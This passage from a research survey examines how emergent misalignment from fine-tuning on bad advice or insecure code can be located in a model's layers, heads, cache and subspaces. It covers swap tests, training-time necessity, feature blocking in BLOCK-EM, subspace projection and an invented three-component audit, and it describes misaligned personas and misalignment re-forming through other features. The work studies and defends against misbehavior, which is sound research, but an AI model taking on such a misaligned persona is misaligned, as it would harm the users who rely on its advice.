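Most of these experiments used LoRA, which may make restoration look more successful than it would otherwise be. Sharma and Trivedi used the same data to train pretrained models to refuse harmful requests, either with LoRA or with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the lowest 12 to 20 layers was enough to undo half the effect of LoRA. After full fine-tuning, it took 30 or 31 layers in some cases, and in others the effect never fell by half. Even with that many layers restored, the hybrid mostly wrote degenerate text. A backdoor trained into a smaller Qwen model showed no such difference between the two methods.

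Loos and Eberle found a similar difference for the cache and traced it mainly to the learning rate, the size of each training step. At their usual rate of $10^{-5}$, a model trained with LoRA to answer in German stopped doing so when given the base model's cache. At $10^{-4}$, 64% of its answers were still in German. Full fine-tuning at the usual rate behaved like LoRA at a rate about eight times as high, with 60 to 62% of answers still in German.

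The fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German at every LoRA learning rate up to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The habit was in the cache after weaker training, but after stronger training either the cache or the weights alone sufficed to produce it. The extra training seems to have given the model a second way to produce the behavior.

To find out which feature of full fine-tuning matters, they also did full-rank training on only the matrices that LoRA normally modifies. The model then gave 53% of its answers in German, close to the result of full fine-tuning. The low rank of LoRA's additions therefore matters more than its choice of matrices. Comparing the methods at a single learning rate can still mislead, because one method then trains the model more weakly than the other.

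Misalignment responded differently. The fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8% of the time. Replacing their prompt cache with the base model's reduced this to at most 2%, but transplanting their cache into the base model produced misaligned answers at most 1% of the time. These results are consistent with misalignment requiring both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights. At rates this low, they are also consistent with the cache and weights contributing independently, with misaligned answers appearing only when their combined contribution passes a threshold.

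## Whether a located component must be trained for the misbehavior to form

With enough training, Loos and Eberle's German-answering models learned a second way to produce the same habit. Swap tests can't show whether models also have an unused second way to produce other behaviors. A restoration test shows whether a finished model relies on a component, but training might have produced the same misbehavior without changing that component.

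Answering this question takes a new training run. Let $v_{\text{train}}(T)$ be the misbehavior rate after a run in which only the components in $T$ may change. The training-time necessity of a component or group $S$ is then

$$N_{\text{train}}(S) = \frac{v_{\text{train}}(A) - v_{\text{train}}(A \setminus S)}{v_{\text{train}}(A) - v(\emptyset)}$$

The restoration test also gives $S$ its base values, but the other components keep the values they learned while $S$ was changing. In the new run, the other components can learn to do what $S$ did in the original run.

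### A model with two routes

Suppose that two routes through a network add $w_1$ and $w_2$ to the margin, and that the model misbehaves when the margin is above 0.75. Both start at 0. Training pushes the margin toward 1, and route 1 learns nine times as fast as route 2:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 0.9\,(1 - w_1 - w_2) \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 0.1\,(1 - w_1 - w_2)$$

The distance to the target shrinks as $e^{-t}$. If the experimenter freezes route 1, it shrinks only as $e^{-0.1t}$.

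| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Margin | Misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training until $t = 5$ | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Route 1 restored afterward | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| Route 1 transplanted into the base model | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Route 1 frozen, training until $t = 5$ | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | No |
| Route 1 frozen, training until $t = 50$ | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes |

Route 1 passes both swap tests perfectly, but training can produce the same misbehavior without it, though this takes ten times as long. An experimenter who stopped the frozen run at $t = 5$ would wrongly conclude that the misbehavior can't form without route 1.

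### Training a single layer or a single adapter

One informal experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code, applying LoRA to only one of its 64 layers at a time. Training layer 21 or layer 41 produced strong emergent misalignment, training layer 31 produced a moderate amount, and training layer 51 produced almost none.

The model with a trained layer 21 differs from the base model only in that layer, so layer 21 has necessity and sufficiency scores of exactly 1. The same is true of layer 41 in the other model. Swap tests would therefore locate the misbehavior in a different layer in each model. Neither layer has to change for misalignment to form, because each run produced it without changing the other's layer. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the layers, including several that would each be sufficient if trained alone, so training overdetermines the misbehavior.

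The evidence is rough. The experimenters tried only four layers and compared the models by plotting the judge's scores. All the single-layer models became less coherent, especially the one trained at layer 21. Adding a fixed vector, the average change in activations, to the original model also reproduced the effect poorly. To get similar misalignment, the experimenters had to multiply the vector by 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41, and the answers were less coherent than those of the trained models.

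Training can also succeed with far fewer parameters than a whole layer has. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by training one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, a setup they took from Edward Turner's team. Such an adapter changes the output of its weight matrix $W$ for an input $x$ by

$$\Delta W x = (a^\top x)\, b$$

The adapter always adds the same direction $b$, in an amount that depends on the input. It has very few parameters, but its effect can still be large because the setup multiplies its output by a large factor. This result shows that training has to change very little for the misbehavior to form, but one adapter can't show how many other places would have worked.

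Training fewer parameters can even increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models on insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after rank-32 LoRA but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They argue that a bad persona is a shortcut to lower training loss, and that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the insecure code without one. The learning rates also differed, so the number of trainable parameters may not be the only cause.

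### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers had already found a similar gap between locating facts in language models and editing them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", then copied clean activations back at a few neighboring layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They also edited the MLP weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a new, false answer.

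Tracing results helped little in predicting where edits would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the editing method's usual target, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

Average edit success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was not much more useful for other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

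Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They think tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights would alter the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

Two years later, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with attention heads and truthfulness. Earlier work had picked 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B because their activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, but adding one to random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

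Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with trained edits, using rank-1 LoRA that could act only through the selected heads. This made the model about as truthful as training with all heads did. Random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, 5 matched the result with all heads. If that share holds for the whole model, about 200 heads would each be enough on their own, although a sample of 24 is consistent with a share anywhere from 9% to 40%.

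The random controls in a swap experiment can't show whether a component must be trained for the misbehavior to form. Haseeb and Tahir found that restoring random heads removed little or no misalignment, so the fine-tuned models did not rely on those heads. But those heads might have learned the misbehavior if the important ones had been frozen during fine-tuning. Nobody has shown this for emergent misalignment, and Wang and Veitch trained their edits to improve a model rather than to misalign it.

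Protecting the parts of a model that a restoration test identifies may not prevent misbehavior. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that freezing the layers identified by such a test did not reliably protect a model's refusal of harmful requests.

### Blocking features during training

Instead of freezing weights, one can let all of them change and penalize training for using certain features. *BLOCK-EM* tests this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 20 features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32. Each feature had to increase misalignment when added to the base model and reduce it when subtracted from a misaligned one. In addition to the ordinary training loss, the model had to minimize

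$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\right]$$

$z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model under training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in the base model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features whose activation had risen in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ contains those whose activation had fallen. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in its harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

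Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to general questions were misaligned after one *epoch* (one pass through the data) of training on bad financial advice. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Across six kinds of bad training data, an intermediate strength removed 93% of the misalignment on average, and the models still gave the bad advice they were trained to give almost as often as without the penalty. Penalizing random features instead worked much less well or not at all.

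With more training, the misalignment came back. In one run with a fairly strong penalty, it reached about 32% after two epochs. The researchers considered three explanations:

- The features might have changed their meaning, so that the penalty no longer applied to the right thing. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely.
- Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't directly constrain, might have learned to produce the misbehavior on their own. But it also came back when these layers were frozen.
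- Layers 1 to 20 might have learned to send a similar signal through other features at layer 20.

Activation patching supports the last explanation. The researchers took the model in which misalignment had returned and replaced its layer-20 state with the base model's at each generated token. After that, none of its answers were misaligned or incoherent. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights can't cause the misbehavior without a signal from layer 20 or below. A new search at layer 20 also found other features that could raise and lower misalignment, with about 60% of the effect of the original ones. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower during long training.

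The penalty stayed near zero throughout, which the researchers take as evidence that the blocked features never became active again. That is convincing for the training data, but the penalty covers only the answers in the training examples, so the same features could have become more active on the general test questions without increasing it. Measuring them on those questions would show how much of the returning misalignment arises without the blocked features.

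The blocked features were thus necessary for misalignment to form in one epoch, but not in two. The two-route model predicts this result when the faster route is blocked. The length of training matters even without a block. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on medical data, they could avoid the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases by stopping early. An intervention that only slows training can therefore appear to prevent misalignment. To rule this out, one can compare models trained with and without the intervention after they have learned the narrow task equally well, then continue training both.

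### Removing a subspace during training

Nadaf used a stricter intervention on the persona subspace that had made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned when added to it. At layers 18, 24 and 30, every pass through the network during training replaced the residual stream $h$ with

$$h - QQ^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q$ are up to four perpendicular directions that span the subspace. This sets the model's activation along those directions to zero. It also blocks the training signal that would teach earlier layers to write along them. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without the subspace.

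The table compares this with related interventions. Narrow behavior is the share of in-domain questions that the model answered with the kind of bad advice it was trained on.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers (control) | Narrow behavior (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed from activations during training | 0.0% (27.7%) | 0% (90%) |
| Random subspace removed from activations during training | 27.5% (27.7%) | 89% (90%) |
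| Subspace removed from weight gradients during training | 26.6% (26.7%) | 82% (80%) |
| Only the subspace kept in weight gradients | 11.5% (26.7%) | 51% (80%) |
| Subspace removed from activations after training | 17.7% (27.9%) | – |

Misalignment did not return with longer training, unlike in *BLOCK-EM*. After two epochs it was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the projection. Projecting out the part of the subspace perpendicular to the model's assistant direction also gave 0% misalignment, so the result doesn't depend on damaging the assistant persona.

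The first and last rows show the reverse of the two-route example. Removing the subspace while the misbehavior forms prevents all of it, but removing the subspace from a finished model eliminates only about a third. A component can therefore matter more for learning a misbehavior than for carrying it out later. Nadaf notes that the finished model may also express the misbehavior in other ways, or that removal after training may be a weaker intervention.

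Removing the same subspace from the *gradient*, which determines how training changes each weight, had no effect. This removal stops the trained additions from writing directly into the subspace, but the original weights can still write into it when training changes their inputs. That would explain why only the projection on activations worked, since it deletes anything written into the subspace, whichever weights wrote it. The gradient experiments trained only two kinds of weight matrix and the activation experiments trained seven, so each result should be compared with its own control.

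The main weakness, shown in the last column, is that the projection that prevented broad misalignment also abolished the bad financial advice the training was supposed to teach. The projection may have removed something specific to broad misalignment, or it may have stopped the model from learning to play any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these possibilities. The narrow measure can't distinguish them, because it uses the same alignment scores as the main result, and a general rise in those scores lowers it.

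Another possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice with the subspace at zero, then behaved well in the test because switching the projection off restored the base model's usual activity in the subspace. Testing the model with the projection on would show whether this happened. *BLOCK-EM* offers better evidence on this point because its models kept the narrow behavior while losing most of the broad misalignment, at least for one epoch.

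Nadaf also tried to remove the misbehavior from finished models by editing their weights. Three edits failed:

- The first tried to separate the general tendency to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad author, and to remove only the tendency. The ability suffered at least as much.
- The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not selectively reduce broad misalignment.
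- The third stopped the weights from writing into the subspace. Adding the persona direction by hand still triggered misalignment at the same dose as before.

The dose test in the third edit puts the direction directly into the activations, so it shows that later layers still respond to it. It doesn't show how often the edited model would misbehave without this intervention. All three experiments measured preferences between fixed answers rather than freely written ones, and all translated the subspace into weights in the same simple way. Nadaf found that the actual weight changes were concentrated in other directions, which nobody has yet tried to edit after training. Blocking weight changes along those directions during training modestly lowered the misalignment rate, from 22.6% to 20.9%.

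### Steering during training

A direction that causes misalignment in a finished model can have the opposite effect during training. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5 models away from the misalignment direction while training them on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter one, with three training runs at each size. Steering away from random directions did not raise misalignment. Steering toward the misalignment direction during training did not install the misbehavior.

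This is probably because training compensates for the steering. Suppose that training pushes a margin toward 1 while the experimenter subtracts 0.5 from it. The weights must then contribute 1.5, so the margin is 1.5 once the steering stops. If the experimenter adds 0.5 instead, the weights need to contribute only 0.5, which leaves the margin below the 0.75 threshold for misbehavior once the steering stops. Training doesn't compensate along a direction that the experimenter removes by projection, because no change in the weights can affect the output through that direction while the projection is on.

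## From test results to a claim about location

Restoration and transplant tests each produce a number, but readers usually want to know where in the network the misbehavior is. Inferring a location from these numbers requires assumptions that are easy to make without noticing, so this section begins with what each combination of results supports.

### The four pairs of results

Researchers first have to decide which scores count as high. There is no standard cutoff, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, acknowledges that such thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. It seems best to choose the cutoff before the experiment and to require that a score also exceed that of the matched random control.

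| Result for $S$ | Strongest claim | Tempting claim that the result doesn't support | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | The misbehavior disappears without the fine-tuned $S$ and appears when the base model receives it | $S$ is the whole mechanism, or the only possible one | Run both tests on the parts of $S$. If the first experiment swapped activations, swap weights |
| Necessary, not sufficient | The fine-tuned model relies on $S$, but $S$ alone does not make the base model misbehave | $S$ stores the misbehavior | Compare the changes in the margin. Then transplant $S$ and add other components to find its partners |
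| Sufficient, not necessary | $S$ can make the base model misbehave, and the fine-tuned model can misbehave without it | $S$ is what makes the fine-tuned model misbehave | Restore $S$ and then other components as well, to find its substitutes |
| Neither | Swapping $S$ alone has no detectable effect on the behavior of either model | $S$ plays no part | Check the margin, and check that the method can install some other behavior. Then test $S$ in groups |

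Each claim in the table applies only to the prompts, judge and kind of swap used in the experiment. When Loos and Eberle swapped the key-value cache, they found at least one behavior that fit each row, but most fit the first or last row.

With swapped weights, only those two rows distinguish $S$ from the rest of the network. If $S$ is necessary but not sufficient, the identity between the scores implies that everything outside $S$ is also necessary but not sufficient. Any argument from this evidence that the misbehavior is located in $S$ therefore applies equally to the rest of the network. The same holds if $S$ is sufficient but not necessary. If $S$ passes both tests, the rest of the network fails both.

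A necessary component may also have only an indirect role. *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) distinguishes "permissive" from "instructive" causes in biology. A car needs gasoline (permissive) to run but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank, whereas pressing the accelerator (instructive) harder makes it go faster. In a language model, one can push a necessary component's activation beyond its fine-tuned value and see whether the misbehavior becomes more frequent. If it doesn't, the component may only enable something else to cause the misbehavior.

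### Four meanings of location

"The misbehavior is in $S$" can mean that $S$ *controls* the misbehavior, so an experimenter can make it more or less frequent by changing $S$. One kind of intervention with a good control condition is enough to show this, even if the intervention doesn't resemble anything fine-tuning did. Drake and Eberstadt's direction from evil and ethical prompts controls misalignment in this sense. Adding it made a model misaligned, although removing it from a fine-tuned model didn't help.

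A claim of control also needs a test of specificity, because the necessity and sufficiency scores don't measure it. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the size of the effect on the target behavior by the sum of the sizes of the effects on the target and a set of comparison behaviors. In the August 2026 experiment, swapping 17 heads raised the margin by 8.0 logits on medical questions and by 4.3 on science questions. The heads' specificity is 8.0/12.3, or 0.65, where 0.5 would mean that they affect both subjects equally.

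Some safety purposes require only control of the behavior. Loos and Eberle suggest that running a fine-tuned model on the base model's prompt cache could reduce unintended behavior, although it could also remove safety behavior that the developers wanted to keep.

The statement can also mean that $S$ *carries the signal*, meaning that the difference that leads to misbehavior passes through $S$ while the model runs. Showing this requires swapping activations between the two models in both directions, using the values they actually produce. Steering at a strength chosen for its large effect is not enough. Loos and Eberle's description of misalignment as "in the cache" fits this sense, because the cache contains no trained weights and the model computes it anew for every prompt.

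A claim that $S$ *contains the trained change* requires a test that swaps weights. Showing that training altered the weights in $S$ is not enough, because LoRA usually alters matrices in every layer, and many of those changes may be unrelated to the misbehavior. Even a successful weight swap does not show whether training had to change $S$, which can be tested only with a new training run.

The most demanding claim is that $S$ is *the whole mechanism*. Transplanting $S$ should reproduce the acquired misbehavior prompt by prompt, and restoring $S$ should remove all of that misbehavior. Every part of $S$ should also be necessary, and no other group of components should be able to produce the same misbehavior. Few studies try to establish all this. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test whether a set of components is sufficient and don't claim to have found the smallest such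 set. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines how much of a set of neurons is necessary and whether separate parts of it are each sufficient.

The whole mechanism may also include components that fine-tuning didn't change. For example, fine-tuning on bad advice might strengthen a signal that activates a villainous persona already present in the base model. The components that turn this persona into text would be necessary for the misbehavior, but swapping weights can't reveal them because they are identical in the base and fine-tuned models.

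### A point that every route passes through

Passing both tests is not enough to locate a misbehavior. Suppose an experimenter copies the entire residual stream after the last layer, at every token, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If training left the final conversion into token probabilities unchanged, the base model now writes what the fine-tuned model would have written. Copying in the other direction removes the misbehavior completely. The last layer's output therefore scores 1 for both necessity and sufficiency, but it would do so for any acquired behavior, because everything that affects the answer passes through it.

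Sharma and Trivedi ran layer sweeps in both directions, and both sweeps must end at this point, so they are bound to agree at some depth. The earlier they agree, the more layers above that depth they rule out as contributors.

Smaller components can be such a point too. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit described earlier, the neuron passes both tests, but the circuit also needs the attention head that brings it "Nobel". Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring two connections in a corrupted run, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to recover the completion. In a clean run, the completion survives only if those two connections and the one from the head to the neuron all stay intact. Denoising can thus succeed by restoring only a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising reveals all of it.

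*Path patching* can show which connections such a component acts through. It changes only what one component sends to one other component. Suppose that swapping either head $A$ or head $B$ changes the answer. $A$ might affect the answer only through $B$, or it might affect the answer directly while $B$ amplifies $A$'s output. Swapping whole heads gives the same results in both cases, but path patching finds a direct connection from $A$ to the output only in the second.

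### Does patching identify a mechanism?

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching can identify a "control handle" but not *the* mechanism of a behavior. They start from Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Association concerns whether two things occur together, intervention concerns what happens on average when someone changes one of them, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one.

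A successful patching experiment is evidence about an intervention. It shows that overwriting the activations $h_S$ with some value $\tilde h_S$ changes the model's average output distribution over prompts $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\left[p(y \mid x)\right]$$

Calling $S$ the mechanism adds two claims. One is necessity, which they treat as a counterfactual about a particular prompt $x_0$:

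$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

The experiment can show that $S$ is sufficient for the output on $x_0$. It doesn't show that the output would have been different without $S$, or that $S$ is the only sufficient set of components, because another pathway might also be sufficient.

Joshi and colleagues object to the necessity claim on the basis of Pearl's procedure for computing counterfactuals. The procedure first infers the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened, then changes the component, and then recomputes the outcome with those circumstances held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second step and lacks the structural model that the other two require.

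They also had language models compare the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of 185 claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supports. For example, papers repeatedly called a component "necessary" after an ablation. The 53.5% figure is best read as "about half", because it falls to 47% without the claims flagged only for conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and because the models agreed only moderately in their ratings.

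A natural reply is that a network supplies what patching supposedly lacks, because its architecture and weights are a complete structural model and the experimenter can run both counterfactuals by repeating a prompt with the same random numbers. This reply seems right for necessity. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching coincides with a counterfactual, and they recommend combining noising and denoising as a practical step.

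The reply works only if the experimenter states what replaces $S$. Joshi and colleagues' formula sets $S$ to zero, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with resampled ones led to completely opposite conclusions about the same neurons. For acquired misbehavior, the natural replacement is the base model's version of $S$.

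It is harder to show that a circuit is the only one that explains a behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyzes a small network in which components $A$ and $B$ each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only $A$ predicts the output perfectly, and so does one with only $B$. The two are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Interventions can rule out both. Setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way.

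More interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that remain, which supports the reply. But the paper points out that its network was small and simple enough for researchers to know which interventions to try. Finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where components may be redundant on some prompts and not on others.

A successful restoration of $S$ in the swap tests usually rules out sufficient groups that share no members with $S$, but overlapping groups remain possible.

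Testing every possible hybrid would show which components matter together, but not what they compute. In experiments on small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. It also found several algorithms that perfectly matched the same network's computation. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right about uniqueness, though too strict about necessity. A pair of swap tests can show that $S$ caused the misbehavior in the recorded runs. This makes $S$ a defensible location, but there may be others.

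### The same dispute in biology

Biologists call a gene or a group of neurons "necessary" if disabling it stops a process, and "sufficient" if activating it starts the process. In 2018, Yoshihara and Yoshihara objected that in logic "necessary and sufficient" means equivalence, as when a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles. They proposed "indispensable" and "inducing" instead, because experiments on genes and neurons can't establish equivalence. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, objects to the reasoning as well as the words. He argues that an experiment shows which intervention is enough in a given setting, and that a circuit may be necessary and sufficient for a chain of processes to continue but not for its end result. Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use the words as shorthand for the results of two experiments,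 which are "a critical first step, not a solution". They grant that the phrase is more ambiguous for a population of neurons, because different neurons may be responsible for the two results. It is also more ambiguous for a group of attention heads, since different heads may be responsible for each result.

### An audit with three components

As an invented example, suppose an auditor receives a chat model and a version of it that someone fine-tuned on bad medical advice with LoRA. The auditor divides the LoRA additions into three components, which together contain everything that training changed:

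- $a$: the additions to attention in the lower half of the layers
- $b$: the additions to the MLPs in the lower half
- $c$: all additions in the upper half

Keeping or removing each component gives eight models. Each answers 100 general questions ten times, and a judge scores the answers.

| Fine-tuned components $T$ | Misbehavior rate $v(T)$ |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0% |
| $a$ | 2% |
| $b$ | 0% |
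| $c$ | 0% |
| $a$ and $b$ | 34% |
| $a$ and $c$ | 30% |
| $b$ and $c$ | 2% |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ (fine-tuned model) | 40% |

These rates determine all the scores. Restoring $a$, for instance, leaves $b$ and $c$ fine-tuned, so $N(a) = (40 - 2)/40 = 0.95$. Transplanting $a$ gives $F(a) = 2/40 = 0.05$.

| $S$ | $N(S)$ | $F(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| $b$ | 0.25 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.15 | 0 |
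| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 0.85 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The auditor first rules out simpler explanations. At least 97% of the answers are coherent in all eight models, so damage doesn't explain the low rates. The same swaps with LoRA additions trained on good medical advice never raise the misbehavior rate above 0.5%. Transplanting $a$ and $b$ together succeeds, which shows that the method can install the misbehavior and makes the failed transplants of single components more informative.

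An auditor who had only restored single components would have reported $a$ and probably ignored $b$ and $c$, while one who had only transplanted single components would have found nothing. Restoring both $b$ and $c$ removes 95% of the misbehavior, but restoring either one alone removes at most 25%, so these two components matter too. The misbehavior seems to require $a$ together with either $b$ or $c$.

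A threshold could produce the same pattern without any interaction. If $a$ added 3 to the margin, $b$ and $c$ added 2 each, and the model misbehaved above 4.5, the same combinations would misbehave. The auditor therefore measures the margin directly, as the models' preference for fixed bad answers over fixed good ones. With $a$ fine-tuned, adding $c$ raises the average margin by 2.1 if $b$ is in its base version, but by only 0.2 if $b$ is fine-tuned, so $b$ and $c$ do substitute for each other. Adding $a$ raises the margin by 0.3 in the base model and by 2.4 when $b$ is fine-tuned, so the effect of $a$ also depends on $b$.

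The sample limits how much detail the auditor can report. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 answers from each model carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. The drop from 40% to 34% when $c$ is restored could then be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −1 to 13 points), so $c$ may not be necessary at all while $b$ is present. A measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

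The pair of $a$ and $b$ passes both tests, but so does the pair of $a$ and $c$, so neither pair is the unique location. Within each pair, $a$ accounts for nearly all of the necessity, while the sufficiency depends on both members. This is the ambiguity that Anderson and Sternberg described for populations of neurons. Because the auditor swapped weights, each of the three components contains a trained change that can contribute to the misbehavior. The auditor may write:

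On these 100 questions, restoring the lower-layer attention weights removed about 95% of the acquired misbehavior. Transplanting only the changes to those weights produced about 5% of it, and adding either the lower-layer MLP changes or the upper-layer changes raised this to 75 to 85%.

The auditor cannot claim that the misbehavior is in the lower attention layers, or that training could not have produced it elsewhere. The statement also covers only one fine-tuned model. Haseeb and Tahir say their results don't establish whether the heads shared by their three models would recur with other training seeds. The auditor would have to fine-tune the model again, with the same data and a different seed, to learn whether $a$ is necessary every time.
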